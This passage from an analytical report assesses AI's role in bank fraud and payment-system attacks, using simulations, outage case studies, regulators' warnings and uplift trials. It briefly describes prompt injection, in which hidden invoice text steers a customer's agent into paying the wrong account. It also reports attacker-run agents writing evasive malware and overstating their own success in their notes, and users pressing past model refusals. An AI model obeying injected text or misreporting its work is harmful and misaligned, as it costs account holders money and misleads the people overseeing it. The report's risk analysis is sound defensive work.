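The theft is field evidence, since the police and the victim confirmed the loss. It was also an assisted attack, in which AI produced the faces and voices while people chose the company, wrote the story and arranged the accounts that received the money. AI mattered more here than in many supervised attacks because it removed the employee's main reason for doubt. Calling the finance chief on a number the employee already had would probably have helped more than the usual protections against hackers, which would have made little difference.

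Criminals can use the same technology against a bank's identity checks. Outlook Money's *Centre warns of AI-driven identity fraud risks in financial sector* describes an Indian government warning about fake video, cloned voices and invented identities. Criminals could use these to pass face recognition, video interviews for new customers and the checks for recovering a locked account.

The warning describes what could happen and cites no actual loss, so it is partly projection. It matters for large thefts as well as identity fraud, because a thief who can open accounts in invented names can use them as mule accounts. The bank may still notice when a new account suddenly receives a large sum, so someone has to get the money out before then.

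### Customers' own agents in US bank accounts

Hale (2026) reported in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* that, in October 2026, US banks also found AI agents in customers' accounts that they had not vetted. The customers had given these agents access to act on their behalf. The news is easy to mistake for another attack because Marcus presented it next to the CyberCartel story, under a headline about banks "taking hits from AI agents".

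An agent that logs in at the account holder's request has not broken in, even if the bank's terms forbid the login. The finding is field evidence of unapproved access and does not belong on the four-level scale. Budgeting apps raised a similar problem years ago, when customers gave them bank passwords so the apps could collect transactions. But an agent may be able to do more than read transactions, since anyone with a customer's login can often move money too.

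The banks' alarm is still understandable. Fraud systems look for signs that a program rather than a person is using an account, such as unusually fast clicks or a login from a data centre. An honest customer's agent may show the same signs as a thief's. Blocking both angers customers, but routinely letting agents through makes a criminal's agent harder to spot.

Criminals might also try to take control of a customer's agent. A model can process text in an email or on a web page as an instruction, a weakness known as prompt injection. A fake invoice could contain hidden text telling the agent to pay a different account. The bank would then receive the order from the customer's own agent, using the customer's login. This is a projection from a known weakness, and the October finding is not evidence that anyone has stolen money this way.

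Such a theft could leave the customer without a clear right to a refund. US rules protect people against unauthorised electronic transfers, but generally not when they have given someone else the means to use the account and that person makes the transfer. Regulators wrote that exception with people in mind, so it is unclear how it applies to a software agent that a criminal has tricked. The bank and the customer would have opposing interests in how it is interpreted.

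## Whether an attack could halt a whole payment system

A thief needs the payment system to keep working to collect the money. An attacker who wants to stop payments has to disable banks' computers for longer than the banks can cope with, or damage their records so badly that nobody can tell who has paid whom. Security specialists call the first a loss of availability and the second a loss of integrity.

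A single false instruction does not halt a payment system, because staff can trace the wrong entry it leaves. Widespread damage to records would be much worse, because even a bank with working computers might have to suspend payments while it rebuilt its accounts.

### How trouble at one bank spreads

Banks rely on the payments they receive during the day to fund the payments they send. Suppose Bank B starts the day with $2 billion in its account at the central bank. It expects $10 billion from Bank A and has to pay $11 billion to other banks, so on a normal day it ends with $1 billion. If an attack stops Bank A from sending anything, Bank B can pay only $2 billion of what it owes. The banks waiting for the other $9 billion may then run short as well.

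Bank A also keeps receiving money. Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's system for large payments, credits incoming payments to a bank's account even if the bank's own computers are down. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, call such a bank a "liquidity black hole" because it takes in money and can't pass it on. Other banks may not know which bank is in trouble, so they hold back their own payments as a precaution, which makes the shortage of money worse.

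### The New York Fed's simulation

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee used Fedwire's records for 2018, when banks sent about $2.8 trillion on an average day. They simulated a full day in which one of the five most active banks received payments as usual but sent none. Those five banks send nearly half of all payments by value. In the main simulation, every other bank keeps sending payments normally.

They counted a bank as "impaired" if its reserves, the money it keeps at the central bank, ended the day below this threshold:

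average reserves − 2 × standard deviation

Both figures come from the previous 30 days. A bank that usually ends the day with $10 billion, and has a standard deviation of $1 billion, would count as impaired if it ended a day with less than $8 billion.

On average, about 6% of banks fell below their thresholds. They were mostly large, and together they held 38% of all bank assets outside the attacked bank. The later journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (2022), puts that average share of assets at 31%. Both figures measure how far the shortage spreads, not how much of the banking system would fail or stop paying. The bank in the example would still have almost $8 billion to spend.

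In another version, banks stop paying once the gap between their outgoing and incoming payments exceeds its highest level of the year. This hoarding only slightly increases the number of impaired banks, but the payments left unsent, excluding those of the attacked bank, average about three-quarters of a day's US GDP. Most are transfers between financial firms, so the loss to the wider economy would be smaller than that comparison suggests.

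An attacker might not need to hit one of the largest banks. On 23 of the year's 250 business days, a well-chosen group of banks with under $10 billion in assets each could have pushed one of the top five banks below its threshold. When Eisenbach and colleagues included the US branches of foreign banks, this was possible on 180 days, and on half of those days one or two institutions were enough. However, the attacker would have to know which institutions to pick, and on some days the large bank was already close to its threshold.

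If the attack lasted five days, the shortfall would grow from $122 billion to about $1 trillion, and more than a third of banks would run out of reserves. That result assumes that other banks would keep paying a bank that had sent them nothing all week, and that the Federal Reserve would not intervene, both of which are unlikely. The $1 trillion figure is more useful as a rough guide to how much help the banks might need than as a forecast.

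The simulation starts with a large bank already unable to pay, so it doesn't show how likely an attack is to succeed or whether AI makes an attack more likely.

### The attack on Bank Sepah

The nearest real case of a cyberattack stopping a bank from working happened in Iran on 17 June 2025, during its 12-day war with Israel. The Record's *Pro-Israel hackers claim breach of Iranian bank amid military escalation* reports that customers of the state-owned Bank Sepah had trouble reaching their accounts, withdrawing cash and paying by card. Petrol stations that relied on the bank may also have had problems. Predatory Sparrow, a hacking group with suspected links to Israel, claimed responsibility.

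The attackers also hit Bank Pasargad. According to Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says* (2025), the attack destroyed banking data. An engineer at Dotin, which supplies software to Iranian banks, later said his colleagues turned to the backup site and found it in the same state as the main one.

Accounts differ on how quickly the banks recovered. Two days after the attack, an official statement said that experts had restored one bank and were working on the other, according to Report.az's *Iran reports cyberattacks on information systems of two banks* (2025). But Iran International, a London-based outlet critical of the Iranian government, reported in *Banking disruptions persist in Iran after cyberattacks target Sepah, Pasargad* that online banking and cash machines at both banks were still largely out of service after the American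 airstrikes later that month. It cited a local report that malware was preventing Sepah from restoring its backups. On 19 July it wrote that the services had been mostly down "until recently", so the disruption probably lasted for weeks.

This is good evidence that an attacker can disable a large bank and its backups together. But the outages were at particular banks, and the reports do not mention AI or describe a collapse of payments between all the other banks.

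### The day euro settlement stopped

A hardware failure stopped two euro-area settlement systems, T2 and T2S, from processing anything for several hours on 27 February 2025. Banks settle large payments with each other through T2, which the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks run. T2S settles trades in shares and bonds. *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025), a statement from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, gives the start of the problems as 08:07 for T2S and 10:15 for T2.

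The outage lasted seven hours according to The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* and ten according to TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025). The figures may differ because T2S went down first. The outage delayed salaries and welfare payments for thousands of people, along with some financial market trades.

Technicians lost time because they first blamed the database, according to Business Day's *ECB's multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025). The faulty hardware had several backups, but they didn't take over. An ECB official told Reuters that the bank was investigating why. That evening the ECB announced that T2 was working again and that it had postponed the day's settlement deadlines by several hours, Daily Sabah reported. Some disruption continued into Friday.

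The ECB ruled out foul play, so the case isn't evidence about hackers or AI. It shows that a central payment system can be down for most of a working day without causing a crisis. An attacker could prolong such an outage by disguising the cause or by breaking the system again during the repair. At Sepah the damage extended to the data, which probably explains much of why recovery there took so much longer.

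### Warnings since Mythos Preview

Financial authorities became much more worried in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated takeover of a corporate network. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Mythos AI raises banking cyber risk concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos* quotes Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), as saying that in the wrong hands such models "can be used to destroy the financial system".

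Both speakers were warning about what could happen, and neither reported an attack. Official documents were usually more careful. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (May 2026) called cyber risk a "potential macro-financial shock" but said the danger was limited for the time being because few people had access to the most capable models and specialised banking software is harder to attack than open-source code. The IMF expected both protections to weaken quickly. Spain's central bank took a calmer view. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) described Mythos as at least another step in a steady improvement of the tools available to attackers.

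CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that on 15 May the British Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said current AI models were already better at hacking than a skilled human, as well as faster and cheaper. Four days later, the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors promised to share more information and map the risks.

Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities across countries. In August he wrote to the G20's finance ministers that frontier AI might change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so undermine confidence in markets (FSB, 2026).

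The most detailed data come from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) found that reports of critical software flaws rose from about ten a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. These figures suggest that people are finding flaws much faster, but the Firefox figure is partly good news because it counts repairs. Aldasoro and colleagues also note that reported flaws increase as the software industry grows.

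They estimate that a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in fees with Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. The lower figure is the price of the same amount of text from a cheaper model, and it doesn't show that such a model would finish the attack.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, came closest to describing a complete halt. In one scenario in its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a hostile state uses an AI model to break into payment and settlement systems, disrupts them all at once and spreads false information to frighten the public. Backup arrangements can't absorb the attack. The ESRB calls the scenario hypothetical and gives it no probability. Because the scenario assumes that the backups fail, it isn't evidence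 that they would.

### Shared software and simultaneous attacks

Banks use many of the same operating systems, cloud providers and open-source programs, so a flaw in one of these exposes hundreds of institutions. This is reason to worry even if AI never invents a new kind of attack. In the IMF staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that the main danger is how quickly and widely attackers could exploit such flaws.

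Until now, attackers have often needed weeks to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, giving banks time to test a repair before installing it. The ESRB warns that AI models can cut this to hours, partly by analysing the repair to work out what it fixes. Copies of one model could then attack many banks before most had finished testing.

Failures at shared suppliers have already spread to many customers. In March 2020, the payments company Finastra disconnected its servers after an apparent ransomware attack, leaving some customers without access to payments. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and the ESRB cites estimates that it cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion. When Eisenbach and colleagues simulated the loss of a supplier shared by several large and medium-sized banks, banks holding an average of 60% of the banking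 system's assets became impaired.

The FSB said in June that hurried or badly executed software fixes could add to the problems, according to MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026). One example is T2, where a software update caused outages on 29 June and 6 July 2026, the second lasting less than an hour, as PYMNTS's *Europe’s Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week* reports.

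The argument is weakest in assuming that a shared flaw would let an attacker shut down many banks' payment systems at once. Two banks with the same flaw still have different internal networks, and an attacker has to find the payment systems in each and disable their backups. The AI-assisted campaign against South Korean financial firms reached many of them quickly but is not known to have stopped any payments.

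### Backups, delay and central-bank lending

Authorities can keep payments going even when some break-ins succeed, but they have to stop the damage from spreading while engineers rebuild whatever the attacker broke.

Judging by Sepah and T2, backups are an unreliable remedy if they share a weakness with the main system. A copy disconnected from the network is safer, although the bank may lose the transactions made since the copy was taken.

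Reconciliation can fill some of that gap, because a payment between two banks leaves a record at the sender, at the receiver and in the settlement system. If an attacker wipes one bank's data, evidence of what that bank sent and received remains elsewhere. Transfers between two customers of the same bank may leave no record outside it. Eisenbach and colleagues expect rebuilding corrupted records at a large bank to be an "unprecedented task".

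Central banks can also gain time by extending the settlement day, as the ECB did, or by declaring a bank holiday. They can tell other banks to stop paying the affected bank, which would keep it from draining money from the system. Delays still do harm, since people need wages and food, but a few hours or even a day is usually bearable.

A central bank could lend enough to cover the $122 billion first-day shortage in the New York Fed's simulation, because it can create as much of its own currency as it needs. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 disrupted banks' communications in lower Manhattan, the Federal Reserve lent banks about $45 billion on 12 September, compared with a few hundred million on a normal day. But a loan can't restore a customer's missing balance, and it is of little use if the attack has also disabled the system that delivers the money.

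Together, these measures make a long halt much less likely than a short one. For payments to stop across a large economy for a week, an attacker would probably have to disable the settlement system and its backups, or corrupt records at several major banks at once. The evidence for each link in that chain varies a great deal:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An attack disables a large bank for weeks | Happened at Bank Sepah, with no known use of AI |
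| A central settlement system stops for hours | Happened at T2, because of a hardware fault |
| One supplier's failure affects many firms | Happened with Finastra and CrowdStrike |
| A stricken bank drains money from others | Simulated with real payment records |
| A model completes a break-in without human help | Shown on test networks |
| AI lets an attacker disable many banks at once | Assumed |
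| Backups, delay and central-bank lending all fail together | Assumed |

Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 test of how well financial firms withstand disruption. The Bank is also preparing an exercise in how authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous cyber incidents. The test and exercise could show whether defences work as well together as they do separately, but they would not establish whether an AI model could cause such incidents.

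## How much current models add to an attacker's abilities

Uplift is the difference a model makes to what an attacker can achieve. One measure is the share of attempts that succeed with a model minus the share that succeed with ordinary tools, such as search engines, manuals and free hacking software. If 30% of attackers get into a test network without a model and 45% get in with one, the uplift is 15 percentage points. If nearly everyone would get in without a model, a ratio of times or costs is more useful. For example, an attacker who needs two hours with a model instead of six works three times as fast.

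### Why case reports cannot measure it

Investigators can see what an attacker did with a model, but not what the same attacker would have done without it. Nobody can say, for example, how the Monterrey intruder would have fared without Claude, and more incident reports would not fill this gap.

Researchers therefore have to create the comparison themselves. In a randomised trial, they assign people at random to work with or without a model, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the model. They can also time human experts on hacking tasks and see which of those tasks a model can do, or count flaws and attacks before and after a model's release. A trial comes closest to measuring how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, but it takes so long that the models tested are usually out of date when the results appear.

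### Trials of people with and without a model

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the main trial so far, which the research institute RAND ran from September 2025 to January 2026. AISI commissioned the study to learn how much models help people who are not expert hackers. The researchers gave 157 people challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

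The challenges included three complete attack chains. On the easiest, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among participants with a technical background. The estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

A trial of this size can easily miss a real benefit. The 95% margin of error on the difference between two equal groups is roughly:

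1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the success rate and n is the number of people in each group. With a success rate near 50% and 78 people per group, the margin is about 16 percentage points, and for subgroups half that size it is about 22. A true gain of 18 points among novices could therefore be mistaken for chance. The trial is weak evidence that 2025 models added nothing, but better evidence that they did not turn ordinary people into capable hackers.

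Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", because AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither figure was statistically significant. Because these ratios exclude people who didn't finish, they understate how much time AI saved some participants if it also helped weaker ones to finish slowly.

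The trial also tested the models with their safeguards on. Half of the participants with AI access had a request refused, and 40% of that group had to follow up at least three times. An attacker using a model without working safeguards would lose less time to refusals.

RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Code on the same challenges, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. In the original trial, people with eight hours and a chatbot had failed at the harder challenges. The researchers' instructions to the agents contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process froze.

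No novices took part in the follow-up, but RAND infers that anyone able to install Claude Code could have got the same results. This is plausible because the instructions were so simple. If so, uplift for novices on the hardest challenges went from about zero to nearly 100 percentage points in less than a year. The follow-up used newer models and also let them run commands themselves instead of advising a person what to type. It can't show which change mattered more, although an attacker would benefit from both.

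In one case, a model used progress that another model had already made on the same target. This saved time and money, so the cost of that attempt understates what the second model would have cost to run alone. An attacker's agent might likewise benefit from whatever an earlier intruder left behind on a victim's network.

The hacking contest NeuroGrid offers a larger sample. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted at least one of its 36 challenges over 72 hours. According to the organiser, Hack The Box, 73.3% of the AI teams and 46% of the human teams completed challenges. The gap is too large to be chance, but the teams chose which group to enter. People who build an AI agent for a hacking contest probably know more about hacking than the average entrant, and might have done better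 even without one.

Models can also help inexperienced defenders. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025) asked 34 people to spot phishing emails and 24 to spot intrusions. With a model's help, participants wrongly flagged fewer genuine emails and missed fewer intrusions. They also relied on the model more when the task was complex, which would be risky if the model were wrong. A study of attackers alone omits this benefit to defenders, so the uplift it measures is not the same as the increase in successful attacks.

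No published trial appears to have compared how well people attack a control system or a payment system with and without a model. RAND's tasks correspond to the early part of such an attack, which takes place in ordinary IT systems. Nobody has measured how much a model helps a person understand a pumping station or learn how a bank approves payments.

### How long the same work takes an expert

The safety firm Lyptus Research used ten professional security experts to establish how long hacking tasks take people. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time at tasks that take an expert about three hours. The length of tasks that models could complete at that success rate had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, more than quadrupling each year.

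A larger token budget helped, as it did on AISI's simulated networks. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex's figure rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from two million tokens to ten million. Lyptus used 291 tasks, a much broader sample than a handful of simulated networks.

These hours measure a task's difficulty, but uplift also depends on the attacker. An expert who gives a three-hour task to a model saves up to three hours, while a novice who could never have done it gains a new ability. Someone who could have downloaded a free program to do the same thing gains almost nothing. AISI adds that some tasks people finish quickly are hard for models, and some that people find hard are easy for them, so a model that manages three-hour hacking tasks won't necessarily manage a three-hour task in a power station.

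### Counting flaws and attacks before and after a release

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares the number of serious flaws recorded in real software before and after Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies in April 2026. Across the products of 21 notable organisations, the count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

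The model's skill may explain only part of the increase, because spending on the search rose at the same time. Anthropic's programme for these companies, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using its models. With that much money, older models might have found many of the same flaws. A better comparison would give an old and a new model the same budget and software.

The figures also give little indication of how many attacks succeeded. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in October 2026 as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but he also treats the strain on the people responding to the disclosures as a sign that the system is working.

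Counts of attacks are also hard to interpret. Attacks with physical effects became less common in 2025 while AI use spread, but ransomware gangs cause most of these attacks, and their activity rises and falls for other reasons. With only a few dozen cases a year, a model could double the success rate of skilled saboteurs without noticeably changing the annual total.

### A worked example in five stages

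An invented attack shows how uplift at individual stages affects the whole. Suppose the attack has five stages and a failure at any of them ends it. Without a model, the attacker succeeds half the time at each of the first four, such as entering the office network and reaching the controllers. The last stage requires process knowledge, and the attacker gets it right only 5% of the time. The chance of completing the whole attack is:

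0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

Now suppose a model raises the success rate at each of the first four stages to 90% but doesn't help with the last:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.033, or 3.3%

| | Each of the first four stages | Process knowledge | Whole attack | Successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 50% | 5% | 0.3% | 3 |
| Model helps with the first four stages | 90% | 5% | 3.3% | 33 |
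| Model helps only with process knowledge | 50% | 50% | 3.1% | 31 |
| Model helps with everything | 90% | 50% | 32.8% | 328 |

With help at the first four stages, attacks succeed about ten times as often, but the success rate rises by only three percentage points, to 33 in 1,000. How much this matters depends on the number of attempts. The change will probably go unnoticed for years if three groups a year try such an attack, but the same rate is a serious problem if thousands of attempts become possible.

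No trial has measured how much current models help attackers with process knowledge. This gap matters because help with process knowledge alone would have almost the same effect as help with the other four stages together.

The table also applies to attackers who already have process knowledge, such as a government group with its own engineers or an angry former employee. If they get the last stage right half the time without help, a model that improves only their hacking raises their successes from 31 to 328 in 1,000 attempts. The ratio is the same as for the attacker without process knowledge, but they gain 297 successes rather than 30. Ordinary hacking help may therefore be most dangerous when it goes to people who understand the machinery but lack the skills to reach it.

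The calculation makes the doubtful assumption that success at one stage does not change the odds at the next. People who get through the early stages only with a model's help may know less about machinery than earlier attackers who got that far. If they succeed at the last stage 1% of the time, the whole attack works in about 0.7% of attempts, which is roughly double the original rate rather than ten times it. On the other hand, GPT-5.5's success in finding harmful settings by experiment in *PLCBench* is a reason not to assume that the success rate at the last stage will stay at 5%.

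The same arithmetic applies to a bank theft, where the last stage is getting the money out through mule accounts.

### Faster attacks, and more of them

Attackers used ARTEX, an agent for testing networks, against South Korean banks. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), published on 13 November, says that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Privileged access means control of an administrator's account, which gives access to much of a network.

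The FBI took the figure from an outside source and gives no typical time for ARTEX or for human attackers using the same methods. "Some intrusions" may well be the fastest ones, so the figure can't be used to calculate how much faster ARTEX is than a human attacker. It does show that a defender who checks alerts the next morning could be too late. The FBI says ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic, but it may finish before the victim's staff can organise a response.

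The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a further warning issued on 5 December, describes such attacks as significantly faster than human activity. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because an executive order requires it to, so the title does not mean that the attackers have a new kind of model. The FBI advises organisations to let software isolate compromised machines automatically and have people review the decision afterwards. This is sensible in an office, but in a plant it might cut off the machine that shows operators the pressure in a boiler.

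Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) gives a more detailed example of AI saving an attacker time. In May 2026 the security company found an attacker running about a dozen AI agents on a device inside a customer's network. The agents wrote malware, tested it against security products and revised it, producing nearly 80 modules. Sophos estimates that the agents did weeks of work in days. They reported almost complete success at avoiding detection in their notes, but Sophos found that the evidence did not fully support this. The attacker later deployed ransomware and stole data.

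Writing malware faster may not speed up the whole attack by the same factor. If an industrial attack takes two months of hacking and ten months of studying the plant, doing the hacking four times as fast saves six weeks out of a year. The thieves who watched bank staff for months would save a similarly small share unless a model could also speed up learning the workflow.

AI can increase the scale of attacks even if it doesn't improve any single one. The FBI says AI agents let small groups run several intrusions at once, and it lists energy, manufacturing and financial services among the industries that attackers have targeted with ARTEX. One campaign compromised customers of a cloud backup service and opened access to more than 2,250 of their clients' systems, though much of that reach came from the backup service being a shared supplier. Sophos also cites a campaign in which an attacker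 using commercial AI tools compromised more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries in five weeks.

By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers, since the tool's developer intended it for authorised security tests, so the figure is not a count of attackers. Skinner reports that CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks on government bodies and infrastructure organisations that involved automated AI tools, but gives no number.

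In the five-stage example, a model that raises the success rate tenfold and allows ten times as many attempts would produce about a hundred times as many successes. Attackers are more likely to get both gains against exposed controllers or poorly protected lenders, where one method works on many victims, than against a single well-guarded power station.

### More skill, and some novelty

Models have improved most clearly at writing exploits for known flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index covers industrial systems poorly. It includes AISI's simulated industrial attack, Cooling Tower, but Epoch AI could not use Mythos Preview's result because AISI had not published an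 average score.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had already used. This was a hard test, because those tools had probably found most of the remaining flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was more impressed and rated the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

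People still had to sort the models' findings. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that about 30% of the flaws that Mythos and two other models flagged in Palo Alto Networks' products were false positives. The rate fell after the company gave the models more information about its systems. An expert can quickly discard a false lead, as Forescout's researcher had to do for Claude, but a novice may not recognise one. Epoch AI nevertheless says Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models, partly because it can check a suspected flaw by building a working exploit. If that check becomes reliable, novices will need less help.

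Better exploits would help an attacker most in the IT part of an industrial attack, such as breaking into a firewall or a remote-access server. They would help less at the controller, which often accepts commands without any exploit, and not at all in a payment fraud that relies on a stolen login.

There is little evidence of attacks that would have been impossible without AI. Google reported in May 2026 that attackers had used an AI-generated exploit for a zero-day, a flaw with no fix yet. This goes beyond the scripts aimed at Siemens controllers, which relied on public information and known weaknesses. But human hackers have used zero-days for decades, so this was not a new kind of attack. After the break-in, defenders would face the same problems as before.

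Sophos similarly concludes from its own investigations and wider research that AI mainly speeds up familiar operations. It describes evidence of entirely new attack types as "limited rather than absent".

### Who can use the strongest models

How much AI helps attackers depends on which models they can get, and these may be weaker than the best ones. Anthropic at first restricted Mythos to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that OpenAI gave only security professionals access to a preview of GPT-5.5 Cyber. Such limits give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers do.

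The limits are weaker for ordinary commercial models. Sophos found criminals selling access keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, so an attacker whose account is banned may just buy access from a broker. An attacker using an open-weight model avoids bans altogether, because no developer can see the requests or withdraw the model.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that by mid-2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The network result is weaker evidence because AISI had fewer networks than short tasks.

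The lag matters less for some attacks because the open models are cheaper to run. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. DeepSeek did not get as far on that network, though, and extra attempts would not help if it always failed at the same step. AISI notes that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the open models and that better preparation could have improved their scores.

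*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) estimated the gap for GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index. Its estimate is slightly longer than most of AISI's range, but the two groups used different tests and models, so the difference doesn't show that the gap had widened. Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months is close to both.

Six or seven months before October is March or April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the lag can't show whether open-weight models have caught up with that model's jump in ability. AISI had warned that its results did not predict whether they would.

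A later experiment suggests that GLM-5.3 is already good enough to be dangerous. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, so attackers have a short time to study the fix and find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. The model did this autonomously in a controlled test, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Industrial owners often wait much longer than Firefox users to install updates, so this method would be a greater threat to them if it also worked on their equipment.

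Attackers don't always choose the strongest model. The FBI reports that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common in the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX that researchers examined. They were capable enough, cost little and had no noticeable safeguards when the user presented the work as a security test. Restricting the best models would do little to stop these attackers, whose targets often have basic weaknesses.

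### Biases in the record

Public evidence comes disproportionately from attackers who made mistakes, as the one in Mexico did. Sophos could study the dozen agents because their operator left the development system on a device the company could examine. In many other incidents, Sophos says, traces on the victim's network do not show whether the attacker used a model, so AI use is probably more common than any company can prove.

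It is hard to estimate even roughly how much models help attackers from known cases, because the careless attackers in those cases may be less skilled than those who escape notice, and may therefore depend more on a model. Skilled attackers might gain less from a model, or they might gain more because they can spot its errors and know what to ask for. The logs recovered so far are not enough to determine which is true.

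AI companies have detailed records, but each company's records cover only its own models. An attacker who switches from Claude to DeepSeek disappears from Anthropic's records and may seem to have stopped attacking. Nobody has comparable records for open-weight models that attackers run on their own computers.

The totals also depend on how analysts label cases. Sophos puts the Mexican campaign in its lowest category, in which a person uses AI to produce something and then deploys it by hand. But on the four-level scale, it was a supervised attack. A count of "AI-run attacks" could therefore include or omit it.

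Many of the companies that publish these findings sell protection against such attacks, so they profit from alarm. Their evidence can still be sound, and they sometimes publish findings against their own interest. Forescout admitted that its researcher might have adapted an exploit more cheaply without AI. The security firm GuidePoint, cited by Sophos, said fears of criminals deploying fully autonomous ransomware bots were overstated. Such statements deserve more weight than a press release about a record-breaking attack, though they too can quickly become outdated as models improve.

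Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI models to malicious activity. If investigators could match a victim's records with the attacker's requests to several AI companies, they could see which steps the model had done and which had failed. They would still need trials to find out what the attacker could have done without the model.
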